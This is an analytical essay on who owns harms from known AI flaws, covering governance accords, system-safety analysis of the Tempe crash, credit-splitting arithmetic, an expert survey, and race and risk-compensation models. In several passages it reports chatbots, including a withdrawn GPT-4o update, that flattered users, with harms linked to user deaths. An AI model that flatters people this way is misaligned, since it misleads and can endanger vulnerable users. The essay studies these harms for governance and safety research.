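Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken the first step, and their evaluators' reports could raise *p* by giving each company evidence about the other. Coordinating the pace is harder because a company that slows down alone receives *b*.

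Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that commits them to four layers of control, according to Baker Botts. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to assess both. An independent committee of each company's board will review the audit reports and ensure that problems are fixed. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models.

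The board committee matters most for known flaws, because it takes evidence of a problem to people who don't manage the product but can order those who do to fix it. The controls focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways, so flattery would probably never reach the committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

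The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to give it legal force. Askell and colleagues compared two older schemes that show why enforcement could matter. Observers generally consider the American nuclear industry's self-regulation more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. The accord currently looks more like Responsible Care. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but nobody has tested this with the accord.

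Cooperation is also legally risky because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports on a proposed class action by AI users who accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking that law by collaborating. An agreement on minimum safety standards is easier to defend than one on how quickly to release products, because slower releases can deprive customers of the benefits of competition. Companies may therefore need a government's explicit permission to slow down together.

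### What governance needs from the other fields

Critics can point out that a penalty can't supply a fix nobody has invented, so in those cases a law can only stop or restrict the release. Defenders would answer that restriction is often worth having. Askell and colleagues give the example of limiting the speed of self-driving cars, which requires no scientific advance and makes the cars safer, though it reduces their performance. Expected penalties also make research more valuable to developers. If shipping a flaw will cost a company $10 million, the company has a reason to spend up to that amount looking for a fix.

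Governance also depends on measurement. Askell and colleagues warned that regulators who can't assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and customers who can't assess it won't pay more for a safer one. A rule that limits flattery needs a test for flattery, and lawyers are unlikely to design one. The need for measurement is less of an obstacle when the developer already knows about the flaw, because the evidence exists and the difficulty is obtaining it. A court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the two sides are disputing whether the public may see more than 4,000 pages of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT.

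Delay is a more serious weakness. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Bowen Wan is thought to have died, and her parents sued more than eight months later. Any ruling will therefore concern a model that the public no longer uses. Defenders can reply that liability works mainly by making managers act before any court rules, since they may foresee a large judgment. But managers have less reason to expect one while the courts have yet to decide whether the main claims are valid. The reply also doesn't cover catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a release could destroy $1 trillion of other people's property, a company worth $50 billion can still lose at most $50 billion. For such harms, Askell and colleagues thought that measures taken in advance, such as international oversight, might work better than liability.

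One problem with advance rules is that AI companies can move to another country. Askell and colleagues warned that national regulation might lead countries to compete for companies by offering laxer rules. A government has more leverage if its rules apply to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU's do, because developers based elsewhere must then comply or give up those customers.

The case for governance is strongest when the flaw attracts users, as flattery does. Cheaper training methods and better tests leave the profits from flattery intact, but a fine or a damages award can take them away. If the same rule binds every seller, a company that makes its chatbot more honest also stops losing users to a more flattering rival, so the rule changes which chatbots the market favors as well as what each company decides. The rule would need a good measure of flattery, because a poor one would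 reward the companies that were best at passing it.

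## The case against a single owner

Researchers in alignment, evaluations and governance can each point to a step at which their work would have prevented the same harm. On one view, this means the question of which field owns the harm is poorly framed. Most harms from known flaws have several necessary causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm.

Whittlestone's co-author moved towards this view in a later comment under their post on structural risk. In the post, they had called the Uber crash "well-described" as an accident that also had structural causes. The co-author now preferred to say that "accident" describes it only in part, adding that when things go wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often "a complicated mixture of all three". Classifying a harm by which of these "mostly" caused it seemed unclear and unnecessary to the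 co-author.

This is a useful reminder, but the list has no obvious place for a manager who ships a known flaw. Such a manager may understand the system well and wish nobody harm. Incentives explain the temptation to ship it, but not why some managers give in and others don't.

### Management and machinery in one diagram

Safety engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. Their older methods, used on military technology and the Apollo missions, look for components whose failure could cause a disaster. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that safety in this model is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how people, machines and their surroundings interact. Engineers therefore can't establish that a system is safe by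 inspecting its parts one at a time.

An engineer using STAMP draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each acting on the level below and receiving feedback from it. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), this analysis should cover regulators and managers as well as the technology. Leveson and Thomas turned the model into a procedure for finding hazards before an accident. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the controllers, and checks whether each control action could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long a time. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might act that way.

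Applied to the Tempe crash, the approach gives a picture like this.

| Controller | What it could do | What went wrong with its information |
|---|---|---|
| State of Arizona | Refuse or restrict testing | It required no application, so it had no safety plan to examine |
| Uber's executives | Change staffing or stop the tests | A manager's written warning reached them five days before the crash, and testing went on |
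| Supervisors | Correct inattentive operators | They had video of the operators but rarely watched it |
| Operator | Brake or steer | She was looking at her phone, and the software gave no alert when it began to withhold braking |
| Driving software | Brake | It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it relabelled her |

At every level, the controller either lacked information about the danger or had it and did not use it. The table also shows how a technical decision and a management decision made each other worse. Engineers relied on the operator to take over while the software withheld braking, but managers had removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. An investigator who studied only the software or only the staffing would have underestimated the danger.

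Dobbe, Raji's co-author on the critique of the 2016 problem list, applied Leveson's work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He defined an AI system as technical components, people and institutions together, and argued that safety has to be controlled across all of them. He drew on seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and found that neither AI research nor policy proposals had absorbed them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the report's mention of system safety as a way to combine engineering and organisational measures, but still found the wider discussion too technical.

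The approach may not work as well for AI, which *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question. A test car has a short list of losses to prevent, whereas a chatbot has many millions of users with different purposes. Competition is another difficulty, because a control diagram has somebody at the top, and rival companies in different countries may have no controller above them both. The method therefore suits cases of knowing deployment better than cases of selection pressure.

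### Why separate claims add up to too much

Joint causes also make it hard to say how much each field contributes. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a new system has a 0.4 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that the company releases it anyway, and a release of that kind has a 0.2 chance of causing harm. The overall chance of harm is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

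Alignment researchers might halve the chance of a flaw, and governance researchers might halve the chance that a company releases a flawed system.

| What changes | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04 | none |
| Half as many flaws | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Half as many releases of flawed systems | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.03 |

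Each field's work alone would reduce the risk by 0.02. These reductions add up to 0.04, the entire original risk, yet doing both leaves a risk of 0.01. The sum is too large because it counts a harm twice when better training would have removed the system's flaw and a stricter company would have held back the flawed system.

The overlap grows with the number of fields. If a third group halved the chance that a released flaw causes harm, perhaps by monitoring the system in use, its work alone would also prevent 0.02. The three claims would total 0.06, which is 50% more than the total harm, but all three measures together would prevent 0.035.

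One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could arrive. Alignment saves 0.02 if it comes first and only the remaining 0.01 if it comes after the change in release decisions, so its share is 0.015. Governance gets 0.015 by the same reasoning, and the shares add up to the 0.03 that the two save together.

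Some measures reduce harm only in combination. Suppose evaluators build a test that finds half of all flaws, and a rule blocks the release of any system in which a test has shown a flaw. Together, they keep half of the flawed systems from reaching the public and cut the chance of harm from 0.04 to 0.02. Neither would reduce it alone, because managers would ignore the test results without the rule, and the rule could not be applied without a test. The Shapley value therefore assigns half of the reduction, 0.01, to each.

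When better training and stricter release decisions each remove some harm, researchers in either field can claim that their work would reduce harm even if the other field made no progress. Researchers who develop a test or a rule that works only in combination with the other can't claim this, and a study that examined the test alone could wrongly dismiss it as useless.

A funder needs to know what a project would add to the work already under way. Suppose halving the flaws costs $10 million and halving the releases costs $4 million. Spending the $4 million first saves 0.02. The $10 million then saves only another 0.01, which the funder may reasonably decide is too little. The Shapley share of 0.015 matches neither saving, so it is a poor guide to what to fund next, though it is a fair way to split credit afterwards. A ranking of research agendas therefore means little without stated assumptions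 about what the other agendas have achieved.

*Unsafe at any AUC* reports Leveson's argument that probabilities like those in the illustration are unknowable, and nobody could measure the 0.4 or the 0.5 for a new model with any confidence. The conclusions about double counting and wasted halves don't depend on the exact values, but they assume that each probability can change without affecting the others, and competition makes that doubtful.

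Suppose half of all markets are calm and half are in a race. In a calm market, 20 percent of systems are flawed and companies release 20 percent of those. In a racing market, 60 percent are flawed and companies release 80 percent of those. The averages across both kinds of market are still 40 and 50 percent, so the simple product would again give 0.04. The true chance of harm is 0.052, because most flaws arise in the markets where companies are most willing to release them. If every market were calm, the chance would be 0.008. Selection pressure thus affects several steps of the chain at once, so whoever could reduce it would have a larger claim than the product formula suggests. This favours governance, provided that governments or companies can calm a race.

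### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository were and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 people rated competitive dynamics.

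For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average score, 3.49, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts who rated it gave an average 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about 7 percent if both made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

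That fall is one of the largest in the study, and may mean the experts thought racing was unusually easy to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. The figures summarise beliefs, and people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices when the whole panel chose its top three concerns.

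One of the experts who wrote about competitive dynamics expected competition to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", as had happened in the car and chemical industries. In this account, knowing deployment and selection pressure work together. The prediction is based on analogy, not on evidence of what AI companies have done.

In the written comments, experts also placed similar harms under different risk categories. One expert, explaining a rating for competitive dynamics, cited the death of Adam Raine and blamed the pressure to keep users engaged. Another, commenting on the loss of human agency, mentioned suicides linked to reliance on chatbots. A third counted sycophancy among the failures caused by brittle behaviour, and described competition as a cause of many other risks. These accounts could all be correct, since they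 describe different causes of similar harm.

On responsibility, Saeri and colleagues combined three ideas:

- **Capability** is how far an actor has the skills and resources to address a risk.
- **Obligation** is how far the actor should take the lead in addressing it.
- **Causal influence** is how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm.

Experts gave each actor a single responsibility score for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The median score for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 across nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scored 4 or 5 across most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

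Two experts who commented on racing disagreed about whether developers or governance actors should address it. One thought that developers could do much of the work themselves, with only small nudges from governments, by forming a mutual insurance company that would police its members, set minimum standards and share safety research. The other wrote that only governance actors could efficiently defuse race dynamics, particularly between countries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, leans towards the second view, arguing that voluntary action is not enough and that competitive dynamics may need international coordination because they cross borders.

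A single score does not show why somebody is responsible. For a flattering chatbot, the alignment team may be the most able to act, while the executive who approves the release has the most causal influence. A regulator may have a strong obligation to act without having contributed to the flaw. All three could receive a 5 yet need to do different things. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal. They also think most disagreement about responsibility is about values, which more data would not settle.

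The study is about organisations rather than research fields. A developer employs alignment researchers, evaluators and the managers who decide on releases, so calling the developer primarily responsible doesn't settle which of these groups needs more money or authority. "Governance actors" are the bodies that make and enforce rules, and they may need technical research as much as legal research. The panel's answer rules out leaving these harms to users, but it doesn't establish which of the three research agendas should answer for them.

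### When everyone is responsible

The obvious objection to shared ownership is that no one ends up responsible, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". Engineers can say that managers approved the release, managers can say that no test showed a problem, and evaluators can say that nobody gave them the power to stop it, and all of them may be telling the truth.

Sharing responsibility can also be a strength, because when several parties each maintain a safeguard, one failure doesn't have to lead to disaster. This approach, called defence in depth, works best when the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups their experts held most responsible may weaken together, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and also tempts them to lobby governments for looser rules. If so, adding owners gives less protection than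 it would if their safeguards failed independently.

A further objection is that a single remedy can sometimes prevent a harm that has many causes. In the Tempe crash, leaving Volvo's factory automatic braking switched on might well have saved Herzberg's life, even if Uber's staffing and software had stayed the same. Insisting on fixing the whole system may delay a simple measure that is nearly sufficient.

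Defenders of shared ownership can respond by proposing a lead owner with named contributors. The lead must have the power to prevent the harm but need not have caused most of it. For a company's chatbot, this could be the executive who approves releases. That executive would require a way to reduce flattery from the alignment team, a test with an agreed threshold from the evaluators, and a check on both from an outside auditor. Contributors would be responsible for their own tasks, and the lead would be responsible for the result, including any gaps between tasks. For example, the lead would be expected to notice if test scores came without a rule for when they should block a release.

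One expert in the Delphi study divided the work on unreliable systems between two parties. The company that puts a model into a product would be primarily responsible for matching it to a suitable use, and the model's developer would have to explain its limits clearly and make it more reliable on unusual inputs.

A lead inside one company can deal with a known flaw but has little control over selection pressure. If users leave for a rival's more flattering model, the company's executives can't order the rival to change it. The lead would have to be a body with authority over all the competitors, such as a regulator or the proposed mutual insurer. For a race between countries, such a body may not exist yet.

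Another answer is to record several remedies for each harm. The AI Risk Repository gives every risk one category, which keeps its totals simple. A database could keep that category for counting and separately list the measures that might have prevented the harm, along with what each depends on. An entry for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might look like this:

| Cause | Possible remedy | Agenda | What the remedy depends on |
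|---|---|---|---|
| Training produced a model that flattered users | A training method that reduces flattery | Alignment | A company willing to use it |
| No release test measured flattery | A test that compares each update with a fixed reference | Evaluations | A rule that lets a bad score stop the release |
| Managers trusted good scores over testers' doubts | A threshold agreed before testing | Governance | A test that produces a reliable score |
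| Some users liked the flattering version | A limit that applies to every seller | Governance | A measure of flattery that companies can't easily game |

The last column matters most for comparing agendas because it shows which remedies depend on people working in another field, as three of the four do.

Experts also tend to favour combinations of measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60 percent of experts agreed with each of these in all four risk areas, and each appeared in more than 40 percent of the combinations they preferred. These are opinions about what would work, not measurements. All three measures mainly produce information,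 so, like the test in the illustration, they may prevent very little harm unless someone has the power and motive to act on it.

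## Does cheaper safety lead to safer systems or faster releases?

The case for alignment research depends on what developers do with a safety gain. A developer that gets a cheap new safety method can ship the system it had already planned, which will then do less harm. It could instead release the system sooner, or release a more powerful one it would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer. Alignment researchers can claim to reduce harm on their own if compensation is small, but if it is large, their work needs help from whoever can limit what developers release.

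### Worked example: halving the risk of a release

Suppose each system a developer releases has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and a new training method halves this to 5 percent. If the developer then ships a system *h* times as hazardous as the one it had planned, the chance of an accident is 5 percent × *h*.

| Hazard of the new system (*h*) | Chance of an accident | Share of the safety gain given back |
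|---|---|---|
| 1 (the system as planned) | 5% | None |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | Half |
| 2 | 10% | All |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | One and a half times the gain |

The risk returns to 10 percent if the developer ships systems twice as hazardous, and exceeds 10 percent if they are more hazardous than that. If a better method cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the developer would have to ship something ten times as hazardous to undo the gain. Releasing more often can also undo the gain from a safer method. Two independent releases at 5 percent each have a 9.75 percent chance of at least one accident, and three have about a 14 percent chance.

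Even when compensation is complete, customers get a more powerful system for the same risk, but people who bear the risk without using the system get nothing in return.

### The race to the precipice

Most models of this question derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper about competition in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

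A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's system works. Enmity, *e*, is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Under three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

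If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team does win, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

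If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*, matters. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's safety, *s*. Its expected payoff would then be slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to *Δ*/*e*, the level at which overtaking stops being worthwhile. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with a system that has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

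The chances of disaster below follow from these formulas.

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, public information about rivals raises the danger from zero to 42 percent. When two teams know they are almost level, they know a small cut in safety will decide the race, so they keep cutting. Teams that don't know where they stand have less to gain from a small cut, because it probably won't change who wins.

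Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case where the risk isn't already zero. Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong one that took few risks. The last row shows a case that the paper's abstract leaves out, in which enmity and *μ* are both low and it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

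The warning about public information also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxed this assumption, so that a small lead improved a competitor's odds without settling the outcome. Competitors who see each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut safety drastically. Public information was less risky than private information unless small leads were nearly decisive. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also let the losers' systems cause harm. This made races more dangerous, partly because weak competitors took fewer precautions and partly because each competitor could rely on the others to be careful.

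Armstrong and colleagues did not model safety research, but their model can be applied to it. If a new method halved the speed that a team loses by taking precautions, differences in capability would matter twice as much by comparison, which is equivalent to doubling *μ*. With five teams, full enmity and no information, raising *μ* from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. A higher *μ* never increases the risk in this model, so neither does a lower alignment tax.

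That result supports the alignment researchers, but in the model, no team can use a safety method to build a system that is both more valuable and more dangerous. All the teams compete to build the same system.

### When the gain goes into performance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge advances by chance through three levels, and a state that reaches the third can deploy without danger. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from the second level, a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would also hurt its rival.

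In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can be content to wait, and if the trailing state catches up, both use only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

Applying the rules to the example's numbers gives about a 4 percent chance that the race ends in disaster when the powerful version carries a 22 percent risk per use. When safety research cuts the risk per use to 16 percent, that chance rises to about 17 percent, because the states now use the powerful version.

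Once both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, they cannot act more recklessly, so any further improvement in safety reduces the total risk. States with higher enmity reach this point sooner because they are willing to use riskier technology. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when competitors are already acting recklessly. In the model, improving safety sometimes increases the total risk, but reducing enmity never does.

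The sudden jump from 4 to 17 percent is partly due to the model's few, widely spaced choices. A small change in risk can flip a state from waiting to deploying, while a real developer could add a little capability at a time. The safety-performance tradeoff model allows for such gradual changes. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version that the research group Modeling Cooperation helped to build. The tradeoff model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve outwards. A company can then gain safety at the same performance, gain performance at the same safety, or gain some of each.

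Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can push companies to use the entire gain from a safety improvement to increase performance. Only a company already at its "performance boundary", where more performance would cost more than it is worth, has to use the gain for safety. Small improvements may therefore not increase total safety until alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach that boundary. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because in this model that requires restrictive assumptions, such as the improvement working equally well at every level of performance.

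Compensation can also occur without a rival. As an illustration, suppose a single developer has an existing business worth $10 million, which an accident would destroy. It can release a system that earns *C* million dollars, and a more profitable system is also more dangerous. The chance of an accident is *C*/*S*, where *S* stands for safety knowledge. The developer maximises its expected wealth:

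(1 − *C*/*S*) × (*C* + 10)

The best choice is *C* = (*S* − 10)/2, unless the market is too small to pay that much. Suppose no system can earn more than $15 million.

| Safety knowledge (*S*) | System the developer chooses (*C*) | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5 million | 25% |
| 40 | $15 million | 37.5% |
| 80 | $15 million (the most the market will pay) | 18.75% |

The first doubling of safety knowledge increases the risk because the developer uses it to build a much more ambitious system, but the second cuts the risk in half because the developer has nothing more ambitious to sell. If the developer had no existing business to lose and the market had no limit, it would always choose *C* = *S*/2, and the chance of an accident would stay at 50 percent no matter how much safety research anyone did.

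### What the 2026 models add

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the type of safety progress matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (as fast as a firm can develop). There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold, but when it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

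In the simplest version, the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant, *λ*. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's rises. Two firms that start level at the threshold can sustain "pacing", in which neither goes faster than safety allows, when:

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Racing at full speed is also stable if *λ* is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the conditions give the following outcomes.

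| Situation | Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Disaster rate (*λ*) | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1.2 | Pacing |
| Disaster rate halved | 0.5 | 0.6 | Pacing or racing |
| Disaster rate cut to a third | 0.5 | 0.4 | Racing |
| Disaster rate halved, faster safety progress | 0.8 | 0.6 | Pacing |

Research that limits the damage from unsafe systems makes it less dangerous for firms to run ahead of safety. It can therefore move them from pacing, which carries no risk, to racing, which carries some risk at every moment. Faster progress on the threshold, which lets developers build the next system safely, has the opposite effect because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Alignment researchers could use this distinction when choosing projects.

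Fudenberg and Koh also complicate the earlier warning that knowing a rival's strength may tempt a firm to cut corners. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowing promptly whether a rival has sped up therefore helps both firms hold back.

Gan (2026) quantifies compensation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's scenarios, three labs race while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety. In the baseline scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

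Gan then supposed that safety research became 1.25 times as productive. If the labs had kept to their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to 63 percent. But they responded by raising the share of computing power for capability research to 61 percent, so the chance fell only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The labs also raced harder when Gan required each lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, though the risk still fell to 53.6 percent.

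A common rule on research spending, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, reduced the risk far more, cutting the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent without any improvement in safety research. When the research improved as well, the labs could go slightly faster under the rule and the risk still fell, to 4.9 percent. The gap between 66 and 6 percent favours governance over alignment research, but the comparison assumes that someone can impose a rule that would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69.

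Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed many of the other inputs, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The labs in the model also lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers, which probably makes them too willing to speed up. The more useful result is that compensation was partial at every improvement tested, even in a fierce race. This result fits Modeling Cooperation's judgment better than it fits the extreme case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

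Experiments have begun to test whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to language models, a safe choice advances a player by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the game lasts nine rounds on average. An unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate reward, but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. People who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players tended to follow their rival's choices.

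This matches a second prediction by Stafford and colleagues, that a capable laggard with a lot to lose can be more dangerous than two competitors who are level. It suggests that a safety method may affect companies differently, and that the one in second place may be most tempted to use the gain to catch up. But the setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, and participants playing for an hour are a weak guide to how a company's board would behave.

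### Evidence from cars, taxis and racetracks

The economist Sam Peltzman's study of American roads, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), made risk compensation well known. Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would be about 20 percent higher without the safety devices legally required in new cars. Peltzman estimated that offsetting behaviour had cancelled nearly all of this benefit. His figures over time suggested that more car occupants survived, but more pedestrians died and more non-fatal crashes occurred.

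Many later studies of ordinary driving found little or no compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use across American states and years. They found that belts reduced deaths by considerably less than the federal regulator had estimated, but found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. A smaller benefit than engineers predicted therefore doesn't prove compensation, since the engineers may have been too optimistic.

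The effect seems stronger when drivers gain from going faster. At a Munich taxi company, drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes braked and cornered more aggressively than drivers of cabs without them, and had about as many accidents. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) found especially clear evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, raced more dangerously as their cars became safer.

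Driving slightly faster noticeably improves a racing driver's chance of winning but saves a commuter only a minute or two. Airline passengers gain even less from a reckless pilot, which helps explain why better aircraft have made each flight so much safer. Early aircraft were too dangerous for most people to use, so making them safer led to many more flights and, at first, more crashes. Both patterns fit the models, in which people use a safety gain to increase performance until extra performance is no longer worth much.

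These studies may miss slow responses, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and governments need time to raise speed limits. A study that ends soon after a safety device is introduced may therefore record most of the benefit but little of the compensation.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

AI companies resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because a small lead can win customers and investment. Compensation is also more likely among AI companies than among drivers, because a driver who crashes may die, while much of the harm from an AI system falls on people outside the company. Modeling Cooperation lists competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation among the reasons to expect more compensation with new technologies than with seat belts or bicycle helmets.

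Compensation also requires that fear of harm is holding the developer back. A company that already releases its best system as soon as it can build it has no caution to relax, so cheaper safety can only help. But if a company has delayed a release because of a flaw, a fix would let the release go ahead. The more seriously companies take safety, the more a new safety method may speed them up, so the effect of alignment research could change as companies become more cautious.

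The effect also depends on the type of flaw. Training a chatbot to flatter people less does not obviously allow its developer to build anything more dangerous. Training it to make fewer medical errors might, because the developer could then market it for health advice. Users can also offset the gain by taking less care. For example, some may stop checking a chatbot's answers with a doctor if it gives bad medical advice half as often. Investigators linked a related pattern, automation complacency, to the Tempe crash.

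Whether a regulator could preserve the safety gain depends on the form of the rule. In the worked example, a rule limiting the risk of each release to 10 percent would prevent the developer from increasing the risk, but would still let it offset the whole gain by releasing a system twice as hazardous. To keep the risk at 5 percent, the regulator would have to tighten the limit as methods improved, or limit capability or speed directly. The White House accord of September 2026 does none of these. Gan expects its audits to reduce risk only to the extent that they increase safety effort, because each lab would still gain as much as before from going faster.

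No study in this literature has measured risk compensation by AI companies. Training on human feedback, which made language models more reliable, may have encouraged companies to release more capable models than they otherwise would have. But nobody can observe what those companies would have released without it, and many other things changed at the same time.

To get better evidence, researchers would need to measure harm per use separately from total harm. Suppose a new method cuts a chatbot's harmful answers from 10 to 5 per million conversations while the number of conversations triples. The developer can truthfully report that its chatbot is twice as safe, even though it gives 50 percent more harmful answers in total. That increase would count as compensation only if the method caused some of the growth in use, for instance by leading the company to lift a limit on who could use the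 chatbot.

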